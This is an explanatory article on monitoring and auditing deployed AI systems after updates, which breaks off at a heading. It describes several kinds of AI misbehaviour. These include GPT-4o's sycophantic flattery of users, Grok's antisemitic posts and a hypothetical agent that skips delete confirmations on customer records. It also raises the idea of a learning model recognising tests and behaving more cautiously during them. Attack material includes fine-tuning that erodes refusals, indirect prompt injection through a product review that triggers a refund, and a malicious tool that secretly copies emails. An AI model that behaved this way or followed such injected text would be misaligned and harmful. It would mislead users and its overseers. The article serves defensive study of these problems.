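# Monitoring and Auditing Deployed AI Systems for Vulnerabilities After Updates

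## What an update changes in a deployed AI system

Monitoring and auditing deployed AI systems means checking how an AI product behaves once people rely on it, and checking again each time someone changes it. These changes are frequent. The company that trained the underlying model trains it further, the company that hosts the model alters how it runs, and the business that built the product rewrites instructions, swaps filters and connects new software. An *update* is any change to a deployed system that can alter its behaviour, even if the model itself stays the same. An update that makes a product faster or more helpful can also weaken a safeguard that passed earlier tests.

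A *deployed AI system* is a model in real use together with everything around it that shapes its behaviour. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic records and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that official definitions often blur the model and the system. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture (the plan by which the parameters combine), and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. This distinction can affect who is held responsible for harmful output. When a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material, it faulted them rather than the underlying model because the components they had built around the model had led it to produce the material.

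### The parts and who controls them

A *developer* trains the model. A *host* runs it on servers for others; *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) gives Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure as examples. A *deployer* builds it into a product or service, such as a bank's help desk. One company can fill several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, supplies models to other firms and operates a chatbot.

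The core of the system is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training also teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, so retraining it for another purpose can disrupt those refusals. A host can store the same weights with fewer digits, which is called quantisation. This saves memory and money but introduces small rounding errors throughout the calculation. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what providers disclose about changes after release, found that Together AI hosted one open-weight model (a model whose weights anyone can download) in a four-bit format, while Groq hosted it at an undisclosed precision.

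Serving software converts a request into numbers, runs the model and picks each next word from the probabilities that the model produces. Small faults in this software can have large effects. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and three days later fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of pictures. The fix did not change the model names. OpenAI did not identify the faulty component, but three days was probably too short to retrain the models.

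The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, and a deployer can change it as easily as any other text. Safety classifiers are separate models or sets of rules that inspect the model's inputs and outputs. They can block an answer, rewrite it or make the model try again. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) therefore warns that a deployed system can behave quite differently from its model tested alone. For instance, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so a customer who moves the same GPT-5 model from one to the other gets a different system.

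Retrieval is a search step that fetches documents, such as a company's refund policy, and adds them to the model's input. Tools are outside programs that the model can call to look up an order or run a calculation. New documents and tools extend what a system can do without retraining, an advantage that *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) stresses. Tools can also change in the middle of a job. Since 30 October 2026, customers of OpenAI's service for building agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) have been able to replace the tools of a running session, and some replacements take effect at the model's next call. Memory is what the system keeps from earlier exchanges, such as notes about a user or a condensed version of a long conversation. Also on 30 October 2026, OpenAI made that condensing run in the background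 by default.

Finally, routing determines which model or server handles a request. A router may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, or switch to a substitute when the preferred model is unavailable. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) reports that at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, a model's refusal on content grounds can also send the request to another model.

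| Part | Who usually changes it | Who can see the change directly |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer; for open-weight models, also hosts and deployers | Whoever made the change; others see a new version name at most |
| Numerical precision | Host | Host, and customers where the host publishes the format |
| Serving software | Host | Host |
| System prompt | Deployer | Deployer |
| Safety classifiers | Developer, host and deployer, each for its own | Each sees only its own |
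| Retrieval | Deployer | Deployer; users in part, where answers cite documents |
| Routing | Host or deployer | Whoever runs the router; customers where the response names the model |
| Tools | Deployer selects them; other firms often run them | Deployer sees the list, but not changes inside another firm's tool |
| Memory | Host or deployer; users add content | Users in part, where the product displays stored notes |

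Much of the difficulty comes from the right-hand column. Users know best what they need the system for, but they may be unaware of limitations further up the chain, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no single actor has a complete picture. Even a product's operator may be unable to reconstruct how a single answer was produced. Schmalbach, an independent researcher who argues for a portable record of the whole path behind an answer, reviewed the documentation of eight platforms and serving programs in April 2026, though not the systems themselves. He found that none offered such a record, only fragments of it, such as the service tier at one and the selected model at another.

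The components of a deployed system also affect one another. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace support chatbot. An employee types that he feels overwhelmed, and a database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside classifier labels the combination a mental health crisis. The model then responds as if to a crisis, and a formal report goes on file. Each component did roughly its job, so testing them one at a time would probably have revealed nothing wrong.

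### Version names

A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model. An *alias* is a stable name that the provider can point at a different snapshot. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page describes one such alias. It says that snapshots let customers lock in a version so that behaviour stays consistent, but the only snapshot it lists is the alias itself. OpenAI moved that alias to a newer model in June, August and October 2026. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest" name. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat in service for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases.

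A model's name doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights constant but may change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them, and it warns that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Deployers who pin a version to avoid being moved to a new model can therefore still be affected by these other updates.

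A *silent update* is one that changes behaviour without a public notice tied to a named version and date. Under Abraham and Bucknall's definition, an undisclosed change to a filter or a routing rule counts even if the weights did not change. The section "Detecting changes that were not announced" covers how often providers give notice and how outsiders can detect a change without it.

### Failures and how testers count them

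A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets someone make a system do harm, or leads it to do harm unprompted, against the intent of its developer or deployer. For example, a shop's chatbot has a vulnerability if it gives a customer's address to anyone claiming to be a courier. A *regression* is something the earlier version did acceptably and the updated version does not. Regressions may not show up in an overall score. Suppose the old and new versions each pass 90 of 100 safety tests, but the new one fails six that the old one passed and passes six that the old one failed. The score is the same despite six *negative flips*, which are individual cases that went from pass to fail. *Behavioural drift* is a looser term for change over time in a system's outputs on the same kind of input, whatever the cause or direction.

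Testers of safeguards mostly report two rates. The *attack success rate* is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the intended harmful output, so 14 successes in 200 attempts is a rate of 7 per cent. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless messages that a safeguard flags or blocks, so a filter that stops 30 of 1,000 harmless messages has a rate of 3 per cent. A stricter filter usually lowers the attack success rate and raises the false positive rate, so it is hard to judge from either rate alone whether an update was an improvement.

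A tester's access also limits what she can establish. A researcher who sends 500 questions through a public interface and keeps the answers has *black-box access*, which means she can see inputs and outputs but not weights, internal states or configuration. She may be able to show that the answers changed between Monday and Friday, but she often can't tell whether new weights, a new filter or a new route caused the change.

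### Why a passed test covers only one version

A safety test measures the combined behavior of all the parts that process its questions. If one part changes, the old score describes a system that is no longer in use. For example, a deployer who tested GPT-6 Sol on images on 23 September 2026 had results for a system that was changed by a fix two days later. The fix was an improvement, but the earlier results were no longer a reliable guide to the new system, so OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

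Filters may reduce this problem, but a deployer who keeps a filter when the model changes still has to measure how well the two work together. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* argues that a filter enforces its rules independently of the model behind it, so safety guarantees can hold when the model changes. A rule such as a ban on printing card numbers does remain in force, but the filter may catch less than it did before. Its performance was measured on the old model's outputs, and a new model may phrase the same harmful content in ways the filter was never tested on.

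Anyone who wants to rely on a published evaluation also needs a *chain of custody*, a checkable link from that evaluation to the exact version being served. Without one, they cannot tell whether the evaluation applies to the version they are using, however good the testing was.

### Monitoring and auditing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) is the most systematic survey of the problem so far. The report, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines post-deployment as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, and monitoring as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. It covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, not wider matters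 such as the spread of AI through the economy. Rao, Keller and colleagues argue that tests before release are not enough, because they mostly take place in controlled settings and because the same input can produce different outputs at different times.

They sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
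- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality
- security: where the system is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws, standards and guidelines
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. If a chatbot starts giving out addresses after an update, that falls under security and, in many countries, compliance too, whereas quoting the wrong refund period falls under functionality monitoring.

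The report draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops, held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The first problem it lists as common to all six categories is the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants said it is often unclear what to monitor and how to respond to an anomaly. They also said they lacked agreed baselines, reliable reference answers and systematic ways to compare models, all of which deployers need to judge an update. Some found it hard to keep up with vendors' releases. The report includes no tests of monitoring methods, so deployers cannot use it to determine which existing ones work.

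The vocabulary is also unsettled. A *flaw* is a weakness that someone has found, whether or not harm followed, and an *incident* is an event in which a system caused or nearly caused harm. Rao and colleagues note that "AI incident" has no clear, agreed definition and that each incident database applies its own criteria. An *audit* is an examination against stated criteria by someone independent of those who built or run the system. Operators also monitor their own systems, but one workshop participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring given so many compliance failures. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing among the questions that are still open.

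Most of these practices are older than modern AI. Programmers have long rerun old tests after every change to check that existing features still work, which is called regression testing. By 2008 the software industry was settling on DevOps, which builds automated checks into the whole cycle of writing and running a program, and MLOps later did the same for machine learning. Accountants developed continuous auditing, in which software examines transactions as they occur rather than once a year. The practice of monitoring a product after sale comes from medicine. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000, so after the thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s health authorities set up schemes for doctors to report suspected harm from drugs already on the market. Regulators later required similar reports on medical devices. AI systems combine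 the difficulties of these fields because they change as often as software does and their rare failures may appear only among very large numbers of users.

### A model replaced overnight

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant on a model that it calls by an alias, and one night the model's developer points the alias at a new snapshot. The shop sends the assistant the same fifty questions every hour, and by morning the answers differ enough from the previous day's to trigger an alert to an engineer. She reruns the safety tests from the original launch and finds that attempts to extract other customers' addresses now succeed 9 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent. She then searches the night's conversation logs and finds three customers whose addresses the assistant gave to strangers. She switches the assistant back to the old snapshot, which the developer still offers,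 and adds a filter for addresses. She then checks that the attacks fail and that customers can still ask about their own deliveries. The shop informs the three customers, sends the developer the prompts that worked, and notifies the authorities where the law requires it. Months later, an outside auditor compares the shop's records with its written security policy and asks why a product that handles home addresses was running on an alias.

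## How updates create vulnerabilities

The shop's assistant in the previous example started giving out addresses because the developer had replaced the model behind it. Companies have also weakened working systems by changing what they reward a model for in training, altering the software that runs it, editing a few lines of its instructions, or updating a connected tool. They had usually tested the change first, but it passed because the tests didn't measure what had broken. In most of the published cases, user complaints helped reveal the fault.

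### Further training on harmless data

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, often so that it can handle a specific task such as answering medical questions or working with a company's own code. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the examples contained nothing harmful. Other groups have since repeated the result on many open-weight models, and researchers published attempts to explain it in 2026.

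In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave it the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark and had a second model judge the replies. The attack success rate rose from 6.2 per cent before the training to 75.4 per cent after it. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent.

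Extra safety training before an update gave little protection. Guo and colleagues first trained the Llama model to refuse with 256 additional examples, which cut its attack success rate to zero. Training it on 100 harmless examples then raised the rate to 85.7 per cent, higher than for the model without the extra safety training. With 10,000 refusal examples, the rate still reached 59.6 per cent. A perfect score on a safety test therefore poorly predicted whether the refusals would survive the next update.

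Ordinary quality tests would probably have revealed a problem with the Llama model, because its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent. Qwen's score fell by less than five points. The results are more worrying for LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that takes less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The Llama model's attack success rate was only 2.4 per cent after 100 examples, but it was 44.8 per cent after 5,000, while the MMLU score had dropped by about three points. A developer who checked only general ability might well have released that model. Qwen's attack success rate after the same training was lower, at 9.1 per cent.

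Guo and colleagues explain the loss as a fault in routing. In their account, safety training leaves a model's harmful knowledge in place and teaches it to connect the internal signs of a harmful request to a refusal. To see how easily training can disturb that connection, they took harmful requests paired with refusals and calculated the gradient *g* of the log-probability of each refusal, meaning how quickly that probability changes as each weight changes. They averaged the products of these gradients over *N* examples to obtain a matrix called the empirical Fisher information:

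F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The largest eigenvalue of F measures sensitivity to small weight changes in the direction where they matter most. In one part of the last layer, 100 harmless examples increased this value 11.2-fold for refusals. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the corresponding value for correct answers rose only 1.2-fold.

This measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gradient of a log-probability tends to be larger when the probability is low. A model that has stopped refusing would therefore probably show a higher value whatever the cause. Guo and colleagues' other tests are more persuasive. When they measured the model's leaning towards refusing or complying at its intermediate layers, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer after fine-tuning, but the signal for complying grew earlier and became stronger. Forcing replies to begin with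 an apology cut the attack success rate from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the model that had seen 10,000 refusal examples. A stock apology contains no information about which requests are dangerous, so the model must have kept much of what it needed to refuse. In the model that had seen 256 refusal examples, the apology only cut the rate from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent.

Earlier researchers had blamed a minority of harmless examples that push the weights in the opposite direction from safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. When they ranked the examples by one method, 52.7 per cent of attacks on the Llama model succeeded after training, compared with 76.2 per cent after training on a random 100. Selecting data carefully therefore helps, but more than half of the attacks still worked.

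It is hard to predict how much fine-tuning will lower a model's refusal rate. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four small models with LoRA on up to five kinds of harmless data and averaged each model's refusal rate over seven benchmarks. Of the 16 resulting models, 15 refused less than the model they came from. Training on code lowered the refusal rate of Qwen3-4B by only 0.3 percentage points but lowered that of Llama-3.2-3B by 64.5 points, to 13.6 per cent. Mathematics data never lowered the rate by more than 5.6 points, whereas general instructions lowered it by between 26 and 44. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little, but the large ones are hard to attribute to chance.

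The results also depended on the choice of test. After medical fine-tuning, the same Llama-3.1-8B model refused 79.5 per cent of requests in one benchmark and 22.1 per cent in another. Seth and colleagues also trained a smaller Llama model on 8,000 patient-doctor conversations. Its score on a medical exam held steady, but its refusals on a general safety benchmark fell by 29.5 points. A hospital that tested only medical knowledge would have missed the drop.

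General safety tests can miss a fault that is specific to one line of work. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusals of generally harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. They then tried to make it break fair-lending rules. It had refused 8.3 per cent of these attempts before the fine-tuning and refused none afterwards, and the share of answers that cited attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7 to 95.8 per cent. These fair-lending percentages are consistent with a test of just 24 prompts, in which case only two refusals were lost, but biased answers rose from 16 to 23. The assistant already handled these prompts badly before the fine-tuning, so the update made an existing weakness worse.

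Other experiments found much smaller effects from clean data. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, fine-tuned the older Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca with LoRA and measured a harmful score of only 3.07 per cent. When 5 per cent of the training examples were malicious, the score was 40.38 per cent. Tan and colleagues point out that such examples are hard to spot. A company that trains on its customers' conversations may therefore not know that it has them. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, found that harmless data made a model more harmful in several of 11 safety categories, while openly harmful data did so in nearly all. In their tests, 300 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of a Llama-3.1-8B model from 0.33 to 96.92 per cent.

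Harmless fine-tuning therefore poses a risk that varies with the model, the data, the number of examples and the training method, so a developer has to measure it for each new version. Most of these experiments used models with eight billion weights or fewer, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest commercial models are equally fragile.

### A changed reward signal

Commercial developers also train models by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals may cover accuracy, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Because training optimizes the combined score, a developer can shift a model's whole manner of responding by adding one signal or changing how much each signal counts.

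OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used daily in ChatGPT, made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

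The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

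Suppose a blunt but accurate answer scores 8 out of 10 on the primary signal and 5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. Training on the primary signal alone favours the accurate answer. If user feedback makes up 40 per cent of the total, the accurate answer gets 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2, so training favours flattery even though the standard for accuracy has not changed. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights it gave each signal, or any experiment that isolated the feedback signal, so the contribution of each change remains uncertain.

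OpenAI's first, simpler explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The later post gives more detail about why OpenAI's checks failed.

OpenAI had tested the update in four ways. Offline evaluations, which run a model on stored questions, generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its own rules for model behaviour discouraged it. An A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new model while others kept the old one, suggested that people liked the update. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off,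 but they were more concerned with its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI weighed good test results against a vague unease about the update and launched it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The good A/B result was also weak evidence that the update was sound, because OpenAI's A/B tests draw partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal the company had just added to training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them.

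The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had to work out for themselves that the model was different.

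### Compression and serving

A host can change a model's behaviour without training it, for example by quantising its weights. The rounding shifts each weight slightly, and refusals may depend on small differences. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a little random noise to the weights or internal signals of a safety-trained model can substantially weaken its safety behaviour. The paper suggests that training may make the boundary between refusing and complying too sharp, so that a small shift turns a refusal into compliance.

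They express this fragility as the average increase in a model's loss when someone disturbs its weights:

Rob(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, *f* for the loss on safety examples (a low loss means safe answers), *v* for random noise, ρ for the size of the disturbance and E for the average over many draws of noise. Two models can have the same loss at full precision and very different values of Rob. A host therefore can't infer from a developer's safety test of the original weights whether the refusals will persist after compression.

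There is less direct evidence on quantisation than on fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues warn that rounding errors may weaken safety, but the earlier work they cite involved faults that researchers injected into quantised models, not ordinary rounding. Compression can also be designed to improve safety. Tan and colleagues chose eight-bit quantisation settings to separate the model's internal responses to harmful and harmless requests. On the Llama-2 model they had fine-tuned with 5 per cent malicious data, this lowered the harmful score from 40.38 to 7.88 per cent. The effect therefore depends on how the host compresses the model, so the host has to test the compressed version.

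The best-documented serving faults are in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which describes bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. One bug began on 5 August and sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version that accepted much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

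The routing bug reached more people than these shares suggest. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a server had answered a user, it tended to receive that user's next messages too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and the complaints seemed to contradict each other. On Amazon's service, the misrouted share never exceeded 0.18 per cent.

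From 25 August, a second bug, caused by a faulty setting, sometimes gave a high probability to words or characters that did not belong in the answer, so an English reply might contain Thai script. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

In the case of the remaining fault, a repair exposed an older bug. On Google's TPU chips, some steps in ranking Claude's possible next tokens (words or parts of words) used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the steps could rank different tokens first. The software then sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic had found a symptom of this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and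 without it the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic's checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and releasing changes to a small group of users first. These missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still reach a correct answer. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints and did not open an investigation until late in the month. It deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared, and completed the rollout on all platforms two weeks later.

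The post-mortem reports a loss of quality but does not measure safety, which the same error could plausibly have reduced too. Guo and colleagues found that the opening words of a reply can decide whether a model refuses, so software that drops the most probable token could drop the first word of a refusal. Nobody has published a test of whether this happened.

Similar problems occurred in 2026, this time in the software around the model. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, some users had been facing extreme delays, and internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks at the lower setting. Users soon complained that the product seemed less intelligent,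 and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

On 26 March Anthropic made another change to reduce delays. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once. Instead, a bug made it do this on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive (Willison, 2026). Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The model's weights had not changed, and customers who called the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so a test of the model alone would have missed the bug.

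InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's own staff did not notice the bug because they were using different builds from the public and it appeared only in sessions that had sat idle. Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code towards editing straight away. She could detect this shift because she had kept records from before the change. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but InfoQ judged that the symptoms matched closely.

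### System prompts

Small edits to a system prompt can have unintended effects. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt asking for less wordy answers. Anthropic withdrew it four days later after finding that, in combination with other prompt changes, it made the model worse at coding. The instruction affected all three models that received it.

InfoQ reports that Anthropic's evaluations were too narrow to detect the resulting 3 per cent drop in quality. A drop of that size is hard to detect even with a suitable test. A tester needs roughly 1,800 separate cases for each version to reliably distinguish a pass rate of 90 per cent from one of 87 per cent. Anthropic has since promised to run a broader set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt.

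The incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had more to do with who could change the prompt. In February 2025, users found an instruction in the prompt for xAI's chatbot, Grok, to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder of the company said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and xAI removed it.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement on X that early that morning someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Any tests xAI had run on the model were irrelevant here, because the model followed its new instructions. Users discovered the change because the replies were so obviously out of place, and a less conspicuous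 instruction could have stayed in force much longer. xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from editing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

These measures did not prevent a worse failure in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI said that an update to code upstream of the bot had added old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. The instructions were to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering, keep its replies engaging and not fear offending people. As a result, Grok echoed extremist views from other users' posts. xAI said that the update was active for 16 hours and that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The company found the responsible lines by running the bot with different parts of the instructions removed.

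Both explanations come from xAI, and outsiders had no access to the records that would confirm them. If they are accurate, the July incident also shows a limit of publishing prompts. A published file contains the text the company intends to send, but the surrounding code assembles the model's actual input, which may differ. Reviewers need a record of that final input to know what the model received.

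### Tools and connectors

The deployer's software also adds a short text description of each tool to the model's input, and the model uses it to decide when to call the tool and what data to send. The tool's output then becomes further input. A firm that operates a tool can therefore change what the model reads, and what happens to the data the model sends, without changing the model or the system prompt.

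In September 2025, Koi Security reported that an update to postmark-mcp, a free package that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service, had introduced malicious code. A programmer with no connection to Postmark had published the package. The first fifteen versions worked as described, but the next one also sent a hidden copy of every email to an address outside the customer's control. Users had no reason to suspect anything because the assistants behaved as before and the emails arrived. A deployer who had reviewed an earlier version and allowed automatic updates would have received the altered one without another review. Koi found the problem because its scanning software flagged a change in what the package did. A safety test of the model would not have detected it, since the model's answers were the same.

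A new tool that isn't malicious can also create a vulnerability by making an existing weakness more dangerous. For example, the online shop's assistant might read a product review in which someone has hidden an instruction, a technique called indirect prompt injection. While the assistant can only write answers, the instruction may produce a strange reply. Once the shop connects a tool for issuing refunds, the same review might cause a payment.

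*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, distinguishes permission to store a piece of text from *activation authority*, which is permission for that text to influence a later decision or action. The shop allowed its assistant to read reviews but never decided that a review could authorise a refund. It accidentally gave reviews that power when it connected the tool. A deployer who adds a tool therefore needs to retest the old inputs with the new action.

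### Systems that learn in use

Each update described so far happened at a definite time, even if nobody announced it, but a system that learned from its users would change continuously. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers the consequences of *continual learning*, in which a model's weights change while it serves the public. The essay describes a scenario and reports no experiment. According to the essay, continual learning at scale has not reached the most advanced models and is still some way off.

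CodeBot, an imaginary programming assistant, passes its safety tests and then learns from its users' reactions. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals who need the code for a legitimate test, and many of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies people, it will pick up the pattern that someone who objects to a refusal usually has a good reason. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less often, although nobody has attacked it and no single conversation has done noticeable damage. After six months, its original test results no longer apply.

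The mechanism is plausible because a model's refusals depend on the same weights that further training changes. The fine-tuning experiments show that harmless examples can weaken refusals, and the GPT-4o update shows that training on user approval can make a model too agreeable. But neither reproduces the scenario, because Guo and colleagues trained their models in short, concentrated runs, and OpenAI reported sycophancy rather than a loss of refusals. It is unknown how fast refusals would erode under slow learning from mixed feedback, or whether a developer could prevent this with occasional safety examples.

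More frequent testing might not solve the problem either. If the system learns during tests, it could learn to recognise them and behave more cautiously than it does with ordinary users. A developer could switch learning off during a test, but would then be testing a frozen copy, and the deployed version would start changing again as soon as learning resumed.

Some agents already learn without changing their weights, by saving notes, successful procedures and new tools for later jobs. The Oxford essay sets aside memory and document retrieval as an easier problem, because an operator can delete a harmful document but doesn't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Chen and colleagues suggest that deleting the original may not be enough, because an agent may already have summarised a bad note, turned the summary into a working rule and passed the rule to another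 agent. They found little research on how to repair these derived summaries and rules, or on whether the bad influence returns once the agent resumes learning.

Their account also suggests that such an agent can become less safe when it selects which changes to keep. After a job, the agent proposes changes to its stored material, and a selection step decides which to keep. If that step favours whatever worked, it may keep a habit that was acceptable only under the original conditions. For example, an agent might find that it finishes faster in a practice folder when it skips the confirmation before deleting files, save this as a general procedure, and later apply it to a customer's records. A filter for harmful content would not catch the saved procedure.

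Chen and colleagues cite some evidence that agents can become less safe through experience from harmless tasks, both on the web and when controlling a physical or simulated body. Gradual change through memory is therefore already a concern for people who deploy such agents, while the erosion of refusals through continual learning remains a hypothesis.

| Layer changed | Typical failure | Who can see it |
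|---|---|---|
| Weights, through fine-tuning | The model refuses fewer harmful requests while its task scores hold up | Whoever fine-tuned it, by rerunning general and specialised safety tests |
| Reward signal | The model pleases users at the expense of honesty or their welfare | The developer can see the cause; attentive testers and users may notice the behaviour |
| Numerical precision | Rounding may weaken refusals that passed at full precision | The host, by testing the compressed model |
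| Serving software and routing | Some requests get corrupted or poorer answers, often intermittently | The host can trace the cause; affected users see scattered symptoms |
| Product settings and stored context | The model reasons less or loses track of earlier work | The deployer, by testing the public build; users who keep records of past sessions |
| System prompt | A new instruction distorts unrelated answers or lowers quality | The deployer, if it records the complete input; users when the effect is conspicuous |
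| Tools and connectors | Data goes to an outsider, or an old weakness gains a harmful action | The tool's operator; deployers who inspect each new version and its network traffic |
| Memory and learning in use | A habit that was safe in one setting carries over to another | The operator, if it logs what the system stored and when it used it |

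## How far safety has moved between versions

A single update can weaken a safeguard, but individual faults do not show whether AI systems are becoming safer overall. To find out, testers have to run the same tests on successive versions. Some groups that have done this found newer models harder to attack than older ones from the same developer, while others found some releases less safe than their predecessors.

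### The dispute over ChatGPT

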